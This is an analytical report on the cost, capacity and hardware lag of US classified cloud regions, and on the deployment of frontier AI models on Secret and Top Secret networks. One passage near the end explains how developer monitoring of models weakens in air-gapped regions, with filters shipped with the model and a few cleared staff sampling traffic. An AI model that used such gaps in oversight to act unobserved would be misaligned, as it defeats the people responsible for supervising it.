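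The provider also loses money when it retires equipment. The contract requires it to destroy classified equipment or storage media unless the department tells it to keep them. It can't transfer classified components outside the department without approval, so it may have nothing to resell. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 and would have sold for $8,000 after four years. Destroying it adds $2,000 to the cost of each year of use.

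### How size and utilization change the cost

Costs that are fixed for a region become less important as it grows, but costs that rise with each machine do not.

| Source of cost | Mostly fixed per region | Grows with the number of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Installing, running and testing a separate copy | Some extra management servers |
| Staff | Minimum team for every shift | Technicians who install and repair servers |
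| Buildings | Guards, alarms and accreditation | Floor space, power and cooling |
| Encryption and links | Equipment for each site | Extra capacity for more traffic |
| Updates | Cross-domain system, packaging and testing | Little |
| Retirement | Little | Destroying equipment and losing its resale value |

A simple model combines these costs with utilization:

cost per used GPU-hour = (v + F/K) ÷ (8,760 × u)

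Here v is the yearly cost of one GPU, including its share of the server, power and repairs. F is the region's fixed yearly cost, K is the number of GPUs, and u is utilization, the share of available hours that customers use. There are 8,760 hours in a year.

The next table uses illustrative values of v = $14,000 and F = $50 million. With 1,000 GPUs, each GPU's share of the fixed cost is $50,000, and adding v brings its total cost to $64,000 a year. At 40 percent utilization, customers use each GPU for 3,504 hours a year, at a cost of $18.26 an hour.

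| GPUs in the region | Cost per used hour at 40% utilization | Cost per used hour at 80% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $18.26 | $9.13 |
| 10,000 | $5.42 | $2.71 |
| 100,000 | $4.14 | $2.07 |

A commercial region with the same yearly cost per GPU, a negligible fixed cost per GPU and 80 percent utilization would cost $2.00 per used hour. The smallest classified region costs about nine times as much at 40 percent utilization. At 80 percent utilization, the largest costs less than 4 percent more than the commercial region.

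At 40 percent utilization, growing from 1,000 to 10,000 GPUs saves $12.84 per used hour, while growing from 10,000 to 100,000 saves only another $1.28. Doubling utilization halves the cost per used hour at any size, so beyond about 10,000 GPUs, better utilization can save more than further growth.

Scale and steady use could therefore remove much of the premium, but the last row of the table is optimistic because a region with 100,000 GPUs would probably need more buildings, guards and staff than one with 1,000. If its fixed cost were $200 million a year, each used GPU-hour would cost $2.28 at 80 percent utilization, or 14 percent more than in the commercial region. Destroying equipment could add another $2,000 per GPU per year, which would raise the cost to $2.57.

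The first row may overstate the cost for a region that already exists. The provider would have the region's fixed costs even without GPUs, and revenue from ordinary servers and storage helps cover those costs. Adding a GPU therefore costs close to v alone, or $4.00 per used hour at 40 percent utilization. This is much less than a newcomer would spend to build a region for GPUs.

Actual utilization could be higher or lower than the rates in the table. The department should know more than outsiders because JWCC providers must report each month how many processor cores are in use and how many are free.

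### Recovering the cost under a price cap

Under JWCC's price rule, a provider can't charge more per hour just because a region is small. In April 2026, AWS charged $6.88 an hour for one on-demand H100 GPU in Virginia. At that price and 40 percent utilization, a region that sold only GPU time would need about 5,000 GPUs to cover its costs, based on the model's figures.

Providers could recover some of the cost through support contracts. The contract copy from Washington Headquarters Services lists cloud support separately from cloud services at each classification level. Support includes advice, help desks, training and documentation. A provider can therefore charge separately for some cleared staff, but probably not for the people who keep the region running.

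The price cap also gives a provider reason to delay installing GPUs until it is confident that agencies will use them. But the contract requires hardware that matches the commercial catalog unless the department approves an exception.

### Do chips make security costs trivial?

In the model, fixed costs such as guards, locks and background checks are small relative to GPU costs only in very large regions. They equal 357 percent of GPU costs in a region with 1,000 GPUs, 36 percent with 10,000, and 3.6 percent with 100,000. They fall below 10 percent at about 36,000 GPUs, or about 12,000 if newer chips cost three times as much per year.

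Expensive chips also make idle time more costly. In the model, 100,000 GPUs at 40 percent utilization cost $1.45 billion a year, including the region's fixed cost. At 80 percent utilization, 50,000 GPUs could do the same work for $750 million. The idle capacity costs $700 million a year, 14 times the region's fixed cost.

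## How much capacity is there, and how old is the hardware?

No provider publishes how many GPUs its classified regions hold. Defense Department spending suggests thousands, or perhaps the low tens of thousands. The newest GPU that a provider has specifically announced for Secret or Top Secret work is NVIDIA's H200, which reached Microsoft's classified regions in December 2025. By August 2026, AWS was renting the much faster B300 in its unclassified GovCloud. Amazon plans to build far more government capacity but hasn't disclosed how much of it will be classified.

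### What a cleared customer can order

The table below gives the latest public information as of early December 2026. Its dates are for announcements or authorizations, so some products may have arrived earlier.

| Region | AI chips | Managed AI services | Services on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret | H100 (August 2024), L4 (February 2025) | Bedrock (November 2025), SageMaker AI | 79 of the 182 on AWS's Defense Department list |
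| AWS Top Secret | Undisclosed | Bedrock (January 2025) | Undisclosed |
| Azure Government Secret | H200 (December 2025) | Azure OpenAI (by April 2025), Azure Machine Learning | 73 in August 2021 |
| Azure Government Top Secret | H200 (December 2025) | Azure OpenAI (by April 2025), Azure Machine Learning | Just over 60 in August 2021; current list undisclosed |
| Google, Secret | GPUs of undisclosed type | Gemini, Agent Platform (by April 2026) | About two dozen components |
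| Google, Top Secret | Undisclosed | Gemini (by May 2025) | Undisclosed |
| Oracle, Secret | NVIDIA GPUs of undisclosed type | Undisclosed | Nearly all, according to Oracle |
| Oracle, Top Secret | NVIDIA GPUs of undisclosed type | OCI Generative AI (January 2026) | Nearly all, according to Oracle |

AWS (2024) announced the H100 servers 14 months before Secret-West opened, so the first ones must have been in Secret-East, and Secret-West may not have any. The L4, which AWS (2025) added the following February, is a small chip with 24 gigabytes of memory that suits graphics and modest AI models. AWS also launched Bedrock, a service that runs models from several developers, in Secret-East first, according to its *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). AWS doesn't disclose which chips it uses in Top Secret, but it launched Bedrock there with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that region must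 have some hardware that can run a large model.

Microsoft is the only provider that names a GPU at both classification levels. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) describes H200 servers that can work together in groups of "thousands of GPUs". That is the design limit, and Microsoft doesn't disclose how many GPUs it has installed in either classified cloud.

Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, dated April 20, 2026, lists GPU servers, two sizes of Gemini, translation, speech recognition and document reading among the products approved for Secret work. Oracle's generative AI service became available in its Top Secret regions on January 13, according to Intelligence Community News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle's Top Secret Classified regions*. Oracle recommends its NVIDIA servers for "larger-scale AI training in classified regions" but doesn't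 name the chips or give a maximum size.

AWS has the clearest data on how much of its catalog is available in government regions. Its *DoD CC SRG* lists the services that DISA has authorized at each Impact Level. Of the 182 services listed, 148 (81 percent) are approved at IL5 in GovCloud and 79 (43 percent) at IL6 in the Secret Region. The shares of the full commercial catalog are probably lower, because the list omits services with no Defense Department approval.

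Most of the basic services are available at Secret: servers, storage, databases, Bedrock, and SageMaker AI, which customers use to train and adapt models. Several ready-made AI tools are approved at IL5 but not IL6, including those for transcribing speech, translating text, recognizing images, and extracting text from scans. The same is true of AgentCore, a set of tools for running AI agents. A Secret customer could do some of this work with a general-purpose model, or build the missing tools on rented servers. Intelligence agencies give their own approvals, so they may have services that DISA's customers lack.

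Customers also want other companies' software. When AWS opened its online marketplace in the Secret Region, AWS offered 170 products from 30 vendors.

The best public count of Microsoft's classified services is five years old. Unclassified Azure Government had over 180 services by February 2026, according to *DCasv6 and ECasv6 confidential VMs in Azure Government Cloud* (Rakeshginjupalli, 2026). Microsoft publishes which services have IL6 approval but directs customers to an account representative for details of the Top Secret cloud.

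Oracle (2024) describes its classified regions as identical to commercial ones in its data sheet. But on its website, it promises services to government regions "after appropriate certification" and excludes some services that are specialized or can't meet the rules. Oracle may still offer a larger share of its catalog than AWS does, but it hasn't published a list that would allow a comparison.

### How many GPUs could current spending support?

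Spending under the JWCC contract gives a rough upper limit on GPU capacity for part of the market. Secret and Top Secret orders totaled between $1.1 billion and $1.35 billion by 2025. If the Defense Department spent the higher figure evenly over two and a half years, it spent $540 million a year. An H100 at AWS's on-demand price of $6.88 an hour costs about $60,000 a year, so that money would rent about 9,000 H100s if the department bought nothing else. If a quarter of it went to GPUs, it would rent about 2,200.

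The limit would more than double, to about 21,000 GPUs, if agencies got the 57 percent discount that commercial customers get for a three-year commitment. The estimate leaves out the intelligence agencies, whose cloud spending is secret, and any machines that providers have installed but not rented. It also treats award totals as spending, which probably makes it too high. Total classified cloud capacity could be several times the JWCC share, but hundreds of thousands of GPUs would require far more spending.

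### How long new products take to arrive

Hardware has taken around a year to reach classified regions, while AI models have sometimes taken two months or less. The next table pairs commercial dates with government ones.

| Product | Commercial availability | Government availability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS server with 8 H100s | July 26, 2023 | AWS Secret, August 15, 2024 | 386 days |
| Server with 8 H200s | By March 2025 (AWS) | Azure Secret and Top Secret, December 4, 2025 | At least 8 months |
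| AWS server with 8 B200s | By July 23, 2025 | GovCloud (unclassified), May 6, 2026 | At least 287 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock | September 2025 | AWS Secret, November 22, 2025 | About 2 months |

The H100 row is the most direct comparison because AWS (2023) gives the date the same server first launched commercially. The H200 row mixes AWS and Azure dates. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5en instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025) shows that commercial customers could rent H200 servers in several countries by March 2025. Azure's commercial launch may have been earlier or later.

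AWS's B200 servers took at least nine months to reach even GovCloud, its unclassified government region. The commercial date comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025), and the GovCloud date from AWS (2026). By December 2026, B200s had been commercially available for more than 16 months, already longer than the H100's delay, and there was no public sign of them in AWS's Secret Region. AWS announces hardware there that matters much less, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that the B200s haven't arrived. It is weaker evidence about Top Secret, where AWS discloses less.

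Ordinary servers are behind too. AWS's C7i servers, which use Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, reached the Secret Region on July 30, 2025 (AWS, 2025). The M7i, which uses the same generation, had arrived a month earlier (AWS, 2025). A week before the C7i reached the Secret Region, AWS added B200 servers with fifth-generation Xeons in Virginia.

Models reach classified regions sooner than new chips because a provider can carry a file across the air gap and load it onto servers already there. New chips must be delivered, installed, powered and cooled, and often need a new security review. For Sonnet 4.5, most of the wait came before the classified stage. AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025) reported the model's arrival in GovCloud on November 12, and a government version was in the Secret Region ten days later.

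Microsoft has also brought some products to its classified clouds quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was still the newest reasoning model on Azure when Microsoft added it to its Secret and Top Secret clouds on January 15, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026). Servers that keep data encrypted in memory reached unclassified Azure Government on February 13, 2026. They became generally available at every classification level on March 11, 26 days later, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government*.

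AI services sometimes reach Top Secret clouds before Secret ones. Bedrock reached AWS's Top Secret cloud ten months before its Secret one. In May 2024, Microsoft confirmed that GPT-4 was in its Top Secret cloud, but its OpenAI service didn't have approval at every level until April 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Intelligence agencies were probably more eager to adopt these services early, and they don't need DISA's approval.

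JWCC's 30-day rule doesn't prevent these delays, because it sets no deadline for the review and installation that follow a provider's submission.

### What older chips cost the customer

A server's memory determines how large a model it can hold. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, and eight H200s have 1,128. Eight B300s have 2.1 terabytes, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Seoul)* (2026), which also lists GovCloud among the regions that have them. A model that fits on one B300 server could therefore need four H100 servers. Those servers would have to exchange data over a network, which slows answers and makes the system harder to run.

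The same work may cost about as much on an older H100 chip as on a newer B200, though it sometimes costs less on the B200. In August 2026, AWS charged 2.4 times as much to reserve a B200 server as an H100 server in Ohio ($98.84 an hour against $41.53). AWS estimates that its B200 servers are up to twice as fast as its H200 servers, which are faster than H100 servers for many jobs.

A classified customer paying the current commercial price for an H100 would thus lose little money on small models. The loss would be larger if the classified catalog still listed the H100 at an old, higher price. JWCC's price rule should prevent that if providers update the catalog whenever commercial rates fall, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

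### Amazon's $50 billion plan

The largest announced expansion is Amazon's November 2025 plan to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. Amazon plans to start construction in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. Customers would be able to use NVIDIA chips and Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

Amazon hasn't divided the total by classification level. Konkel reported that in June 2026 Dave Levy, the company's public-sector head, still described it as up to $50 billion for all three kinds of region. GovCloud could easily receive most of the money, since it serves many more customers than the other two.

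If a modern GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 GPUs. The table below gives estimates for three possible classified shares of that capacity. The yearly price assumes agencies rent every GPU at GovCloud's August 2026 reservation rate for B300s, about $128,000 per GPU per year.

| Classified share of the plan | Power | GPUs | Yearly price if fully rented |
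|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 megawatts | 65,000 | $8.3 billion |
| 25% | 325 megawatts | 162,500 | $20.8 billion |
| 50% | 650 megawatts | 325,000 | $41.6 billion |

Even the 10 percent case would be several times as large as anything JWCC spending could have supported by 2025. It would also remove much of the extra cost per GPU that comes with a small region. In the earlier cost model, spreading $50 million of fixed costs over 65,000 GPUs adds about 5 percent to the yearly cost of each one.

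There was little public evidence of progress by late 2026. Amazon had not announced a finished data center under the plan, and most of what it presented as part of the commitment was software, such as the wider choice of AI models in AWS GovCloud. A large data center usually takes more than a year to build, so a project that broke ground in 2026 would probably add little classified capacity before 2027 or 2028.

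Amazon could also spend less than $50 billion, since the figure is "up to" that amount. The company can build in stages and stop if agencies don't buy, so $50 billion is better treated as a maximum than as a forecast.

### CoreWeave, the nuclear labs and smaller installations

A cloud company can also add capacity without building its own classified region. On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI developers, announced that it would work with the defense contractor Leidos to put its AI platform in accredited facilities. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). The arrangement could save CoreWeave years of work on clearances and approvals. The companies have not published a capacity figure, so the deployment could be a few racks or a large cluster.

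The nuclear weapons cloud that NNSA set up with AWS in June 2026 is mainly a new use of classified computing. NNSA plans to connect its laboratories, factories and other sites so they can share design tools, simulations and data. The cloud will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. NNSA didn't disclose the cloud's size or whether it has its own hardware or uses machines in AWS's existing Secret regions. AWS admitted private contractors to Secret-East the same day it set up the NNSA cloud, and they will add to demand there too.

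Agencies can also install a provider's equipment in their own buildings. AWS has IL6 approval for Outposts, racks that extend its cloud to a customer's site, and for Snowball Edge, a portable device. Microsoft sells Azure Local and Azure Stack Edge for similar purposes, but the customer has to get the physical equipment accredited. Oracle has a portable product called Roving Edge. These systems are useful on a ship or at a remote base, but an agency that wants thousands of GPUs would have to provide the building, power and cooling itself.

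Google relies on installations for all its classified work, and it seems to have had few of them. In April 2026, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that Google had little hardware inside its accredited boundary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*. It also reported that Google and the Pentagon were discussing more GPU racks and the first classified use of TPUs, the Google chips that run most of its commercial Gemini service. The two sides signed an agreement for classified AI work on April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), but it isn't publicly known whether any TPUs have been installed as a result.

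### Comparison with commercial capacity

A single commercial cluster could already be larger than the Defense Department's whole stock of classified cloud GPUs. When AWS launched its H100 servers in 2023, it connected up to 20,000 H100s in one cluster. That is more than twice the 9,000 that JWCC's classified spending could have rented at on-demand prices.

The gap is much wider for planned capacity. In August 2026, AWS and NVIDIA announced plans to deploy 2 million GPUs, and 100,000 GPUs, or 5 percent of that number, for federal "AI factories", which are data centers built for AI (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). At 2 kilowatts each, the 2 million GPUs would need about 4 gigawatts, three times the power of Amazon's entire government plan, and the federal GPUs would need 200 megawatts.

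The 100,000 federal GPUs may be part of the $50 billion plan, so adding the two could count the same chips twice. The federal GPUs also may not all be in classified regions. If a fifth of them went to Secret and Top Secret regions, classified customers would get 20,000. AWS could put that many in one commercial cluster three years earlier, though those chips were much slower.

### What limits growth?

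Chip supply is probably not the main limit on adding a few thousand GPUs to a classified region. AWS had enough B300s to supply GovCloud by August 2026, and Google Cloud says its air-gapped customers can run Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300. But to add hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the provider would have to divert chips from commercial customers who might pay sooner and use them more.

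Power matters mainly at that larger scale. Ten thousand GPUs at 2 kilowatts each need 20 megawatts, which a large data center can often supply. The room can be a tighter limit because the densest new AI racks need liquid cooling, and a provider that rebuilds an accredited room to install it may need another security review.

Constantin describes clearance as the constraint on the CoreWeave project, which is plausible for a newcomer with no approved buildings or cleared staff. But Google had both Secret and Top Secret approval by May 2025 and reportedly still had little classified hardware 11 months later, so a lack of clearance doesn't explain its small capacity. Besides accreditation, a provider needs a customer willing to pay for the machines.

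The evidence on demand is mixed. The Pentagon's talks with Google suggest that the department wanted more classified AI computing than it had, and Microsoft was expanding its GPU capacity at both levels in late 2025. But *AWS Launches $1B IC Cloud Incentive Program, Expands AI Investments* (Edwards, 2026) reports that AWS offered intelligence agencies $1 billion in incentives to move work to its cloud. AWS would have less reason to do that if many customers were already waiting for its existing machines, although the incentives also help it compete with rivals.

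Budgets will probably limit the large plans more than anything else. Renting 65,000 B300s, a tenth of Amazon's planned capacity, would cost $8.3 billion a year at GovCloud's reservation rate, or about $3.6 billion with a 57 percent discount. The lower figure is more than six times the $540 million a year that JWCC's classified orders averaged under the assumptions above, and that money also covered storage, databases and ordinary servers. Unless the intelligence agencies' secret budgets cover the difference, Congress would have to fund a large increase before a provider could rent out that many classified GPUs.

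## Can frontier models be served at classified levels?

Providers already serve frontier models at the Secret and Top Secret levels. OpenAI's GPT-4 was running in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud by May 2024, and models from Anthropic, Google and xAI have since become available on classified networks. Serving chat to 100,000 people would take an estimated 75 to 200 eight-GPU servers at the busiest times, which classified regions can probably supply. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can use far more computing per person. Current capacity could probably support agents for several thousand people, but not for the whole workforce.

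### Which models have run on classified networks

The dates below are when each deployment became public, so some models may have been in place earlier. Companies usually name the model but rarely the agencies that use it.

| Date | Model | Level | Infrastructure | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI GPT-4 | Top Secret | Microsoft | Intelligence agencies |
| January 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Top Secret | AWS | Undisclosed |
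| May 2025 | Google Gemini | Secret and Top Secret | Google Distributed Cloud | Undisclosed |
| August 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Classified network for nuclear weapons research | Venado supercomputer | Three nuclear weapons laboratories |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Secret | AWS | Undisclosed |
| January 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 | Secret and Top Secret | Microsoft | Undisclosed |
| By early 2026 | Claude, version undisclosed | Classified, exact levels undisclosed | Palantir's Maven software | Defense Department, until it switched to other models |
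| By September 2026 | ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, versions undisclosed | Classified, exact levels undisclosed | Palantir's Maven software | Defense Department |

A Microsoft executive told Manson (2024) that the GPT-4 service was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that Microsoft spent 18 months on it and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Much of that work probably didn't have to be repeated for later models.

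OpenAI's o3 runs on a government supercomputer rather than in a cloud region. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in January 2025 to put a reasoning model on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each with one GPU. Los Alamos shares it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists planned to use the models.

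When Los Alamos moved Venado to a secure network, several unclassified research projects lost access to it. This is a major reason the laboratory planned two more AI supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

The Defense Department's best-known classified use is in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access again on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Some of these people may never use Maven's language models, so the total is an upper limit on the number who do.

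The table has no dated entries for Meta's Llama models or Microsoft's own models. Meta lets others download Llama's weights, so an agency or contractor could install it on classified machines without a public announcement. Microsoft has mainly hosted OpenAI's models in its classified clouds.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which offers xAI's Grok models) and Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup. The agreements cover IL6 and "IL7", which isn't on DISA's scale. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "IL7" as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

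The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies don't prove that the companies' models were running. Some companies were still settling their contracts, and the Pentagon did not disclose when the models would arrive or what it would pay. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use.

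Almost five months later, Mazol was still describing a wider rollout as a plan. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes him as saying the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs. Most Defense Department staff who use generative AI do so on GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that opened in December 2025. It had 1.7 million users by September 2026, and about 500,000 of them used AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher count. Use on classified networks is probably much smaller, but these figures show how large it could become.

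### The removal of Claude

Anthropic is missing from the May list because of a contract dispute. The company wanted terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. After talks collapsed in late February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems.

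Anthropic sued, and a judge issued an injunction against the government's actions (Washington Technology, *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*, 2026). In late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). But the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law, and in September the case over that designation was still before a federal appeals court in Washington.

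On September 10, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, estimated that the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude and would finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending the decision to drop Claude, so his account is weak evidence about which model works best.

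The dispute was over permitted uses, not over whether Claude could run on classified systems. Some agencies may have kept using Anthropic's models. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that the public could not yet buy. The reports don't establish whether Mythos ran on a classified network.

### Moving a model across the air gap

Serving a model at a classified level starts with bringing in its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Securing the drive is harder, because anyone who copied it would have the model. Keating (2026) reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI staff brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases with armed guards. Keating writes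 that the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to the secure network in August, with the model already installed.

Staff next load the weights onto approved servers, along with the software that divides the model among GPUs and handles requests. A laboratory or cloud region that already runs a large model has most of this software. Staff can check that nobody has altered the weights by comparing the copied file's digital fingerprint with that of the developer's original.

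Testing and approval can take much longer than the transfer. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on February 9, 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Staff got access 203 days later, on August 31. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before that. The service was unclassified and had no air gap to cross, so the air gap explains only part of the delay in getting AI to government users.

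Developers can't monitor a model in a classified region the way they do on a commercial service, where they can scan requests for misuse and send a fix the same day. The automated filters have to be installed with the model, and only cleared people can read what they flag. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department limits its models to the cloud, keeps OpenAI's own safety systems in place and keeps cleared OpenAI staff involved. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*, OpenAI promised a careful review of the nuclear laboratories' proposed uses, along with safety advice from cleared researchers.

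Restricting the model to the cloud matters because a model running on a laptop or in a vehicle in the field would be much harder to supervise. But outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works. A few cleared employees could review only a small sample of the traffic from tens of thousands of users, and they might not be able to show a worrying example to the colleagues who trained the model.

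Replacing a model means repeating most of these steps. The region also needs enough spare servers to run the old and new versions together while customers test their software. Switching to another company's model takes more work, because instructions written for one model may give worse results with another. The military's move away from Claude was about 90 percent complete after more than six months, even though senior leaders had ordered it.

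### How far behind are classified users?

The gap between a model's public release and its first known classified availability has shrunk from 14 months to about five weeks.

| Model | Public release | Classified availability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Azure Top Secret, by May 2024 | About 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | AWS Top Secret, January 2025 | About 7 months |
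| o3 | April 2025 | Venado, August 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AWS Secret, November 2025 | About 2 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret, January 2026 | About 5 weeks |

The trend probably looks better than most users' experience. The early delays include the time to build the services, and companies have more reason to publicize a fast update than a slow one. Some agencies in a region may also not have approved a model when it arrives there.

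Updates may also have slowed after January 2026. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies could use GPT-5.6 models for unclassified work by August 4. The newest OpenAI model publicly identified in a classified cloud was still GPT-5.2. Classified users may have had something more recent, since Michael mentioned "newer versions" of ChatGPT in Maven without giving their numbers.

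A delay matters more when new models come out more often. If a developer releases a model every four months, a two-month delay leaves classified users one version behind half the time. A 14-month delay would keep them at least three versions behind at all times.

### How many servers does chat need?

Suppose that 100,000 people, about as many as have Maven accounts, each use 100,000 tokens a day, a generous allowance equal to roughly 75,000 words of questions, documents and answers. Together they use 10 billion tokens a day, or an average of about 116,000 a second. Most people work during the day and a crisis could bring many of them online at once, so the provider might plan for five times the average.

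The number of servers then depends on throughput, the number of tokens a server can process each second. It varies with the model, the chips and the length of the requests. Published prices allow a rough estimate. If customers send nine input tokens for every output token, a million tokens cost $4.13 at AWS's commercial prices for GPT-5.4. An eight-H100 server rents for $41.53 an hour in Ohio, so it would have to process about 2,800 tokens a second to earn as much from GPT-5.4 as from rent. An eight-B300 server, at $112.32 an hour, would need to process about 7,600.

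These are break-even rates, not measurements. Actual throughput could be higher if token sales are very profitable, or lower if a provider accepts less than the rental price. The middle row below uses a round 5,000 tokens a second, and the last column assumes each person's agents use 100 times as many tokens as chat.

| Tokens per second per server | Servers for average chat use | Servers for peak chat use | Servers for peak agent use |
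|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 41 | 207 | 20,700 |
| 5,000 | 23 | 116 | 11,600 |
| 7,600 | 15 | 76 | 7,600 |

At 5,000 tokens a second per GPU, peak chat use takes about 930 GPUs. JWCC's classified spending could rent an estimated 2,200 H100s if a quarter of it goes to GPUs, or 9,000 if all of it does, and either would be enough. If all 500,000 of GenAI.mil's heavy users chatted the same amount on a classified network, they would need about 4,600 GPUs, which only the higher estimate would cover.

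The estimate for Venado is similar. If its 15,000 expected users each consumed 100,000 tokens a day and throughput per chip were the same, peak use would occupy about 140 of its 2,560 chips, or 5 percent. Yet Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. Scientists may each use far more than 100,000 tokens a day, or the laboratory may have given o3 only a small part of the machine.

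The Pentagon wants several suppliers, which sets a minimum cost because each model needs its own servers at each classification level, even when few people use it. Five models, each with two servers in each of two regions at both Secret and Top Secret, would need 40 servers, more than the 23 that the average chat load requires.

### Token prices and the cost of waiting servers

No provider publishes token prices for its Secret or Top Secret regions. The closest public price is GovCloud's price for GPT-5.4, which is 20 percent higher than the commercial price. At nine input tokens per output token, serving the 100,000 chat users would cost $18.1 million a year in GovCloud and $15.1 million in the commercial cloud, a difference of $30 per person per year.

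Renting enough servers for peak use would cost over six times what the same users would pay by the token, mainly because four-fifths of the servers' capacity would go unused on average. At GovCloud's reservation rate for B300s, the 116 servers would cost about $119 million a year, or $1,190 per person.

A Secret region has few other customers for that spare capacity. If a provider charged GovCloud's token price there and kept enough servers for peak demand, it would collect $18 million from machines that could rent for $119 million. It could charge more per token, make users wait at busy times, or sell the spare hours for other work. In any case, the total would still be small compared with the Maven contract's ceiling of more than $1 billion.

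### Will agents use up the capacity?

Pentagon officials are worried about computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026, "We don't have the capacity," referring to both the military and industry. Mazol called secure computing "very expensive". He was also asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a plan for government-owned, contractor-run data centers, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

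The arithmetic supports their concern if everyone gets agents. At 5,000 tokens a second per server, running agents for 100,000 people would take 11,600 servers at peak, or about 93,000 GPUs, ten times as many as JWCC's classified spending could have rented. Renting them would cost $11.9 billion a year at GovCloud's B300 rate.

However, agents don't need to run during office hours. An agent that checks a large set of reports, for example, can often run overnight. Spreading the work evenly over 24 hours removes the fivefold peak and cuts the requirement to about 2,300 servers, which would cost $2.4 billion a year.

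Smaller models could reduce the requirement further. Stanley wants the department to match the size of the model to each job so that it spends less on serving. If a model ten times as fast could handle 80 percent of the agents' tokens, the requirement would fall to about 650 servers and $660 million a year. That is still more than the $540 million a year that JWCC's classified orders averaged for all kinds of computing, but only by about 22 percent.

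Agents can also use servers that would otherwise sit idle. Of the 116 servers for peak chat use, about 93 are free on average. They could process 40 billion tokens a day, enough for 4,000 people's agents, provided the agents paused whenever chat became busy.

Demand for agents at classified levels is unclear. GenAI.mil users had created 100,000 agents by April 2026, but many are probably simple assistants with saved instructions. One official complained to Vincent in September that users couldn't connect other software to GenAI.mil or build agents there. The same official could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. If tools like that reached classified networks, use could rise quickly.

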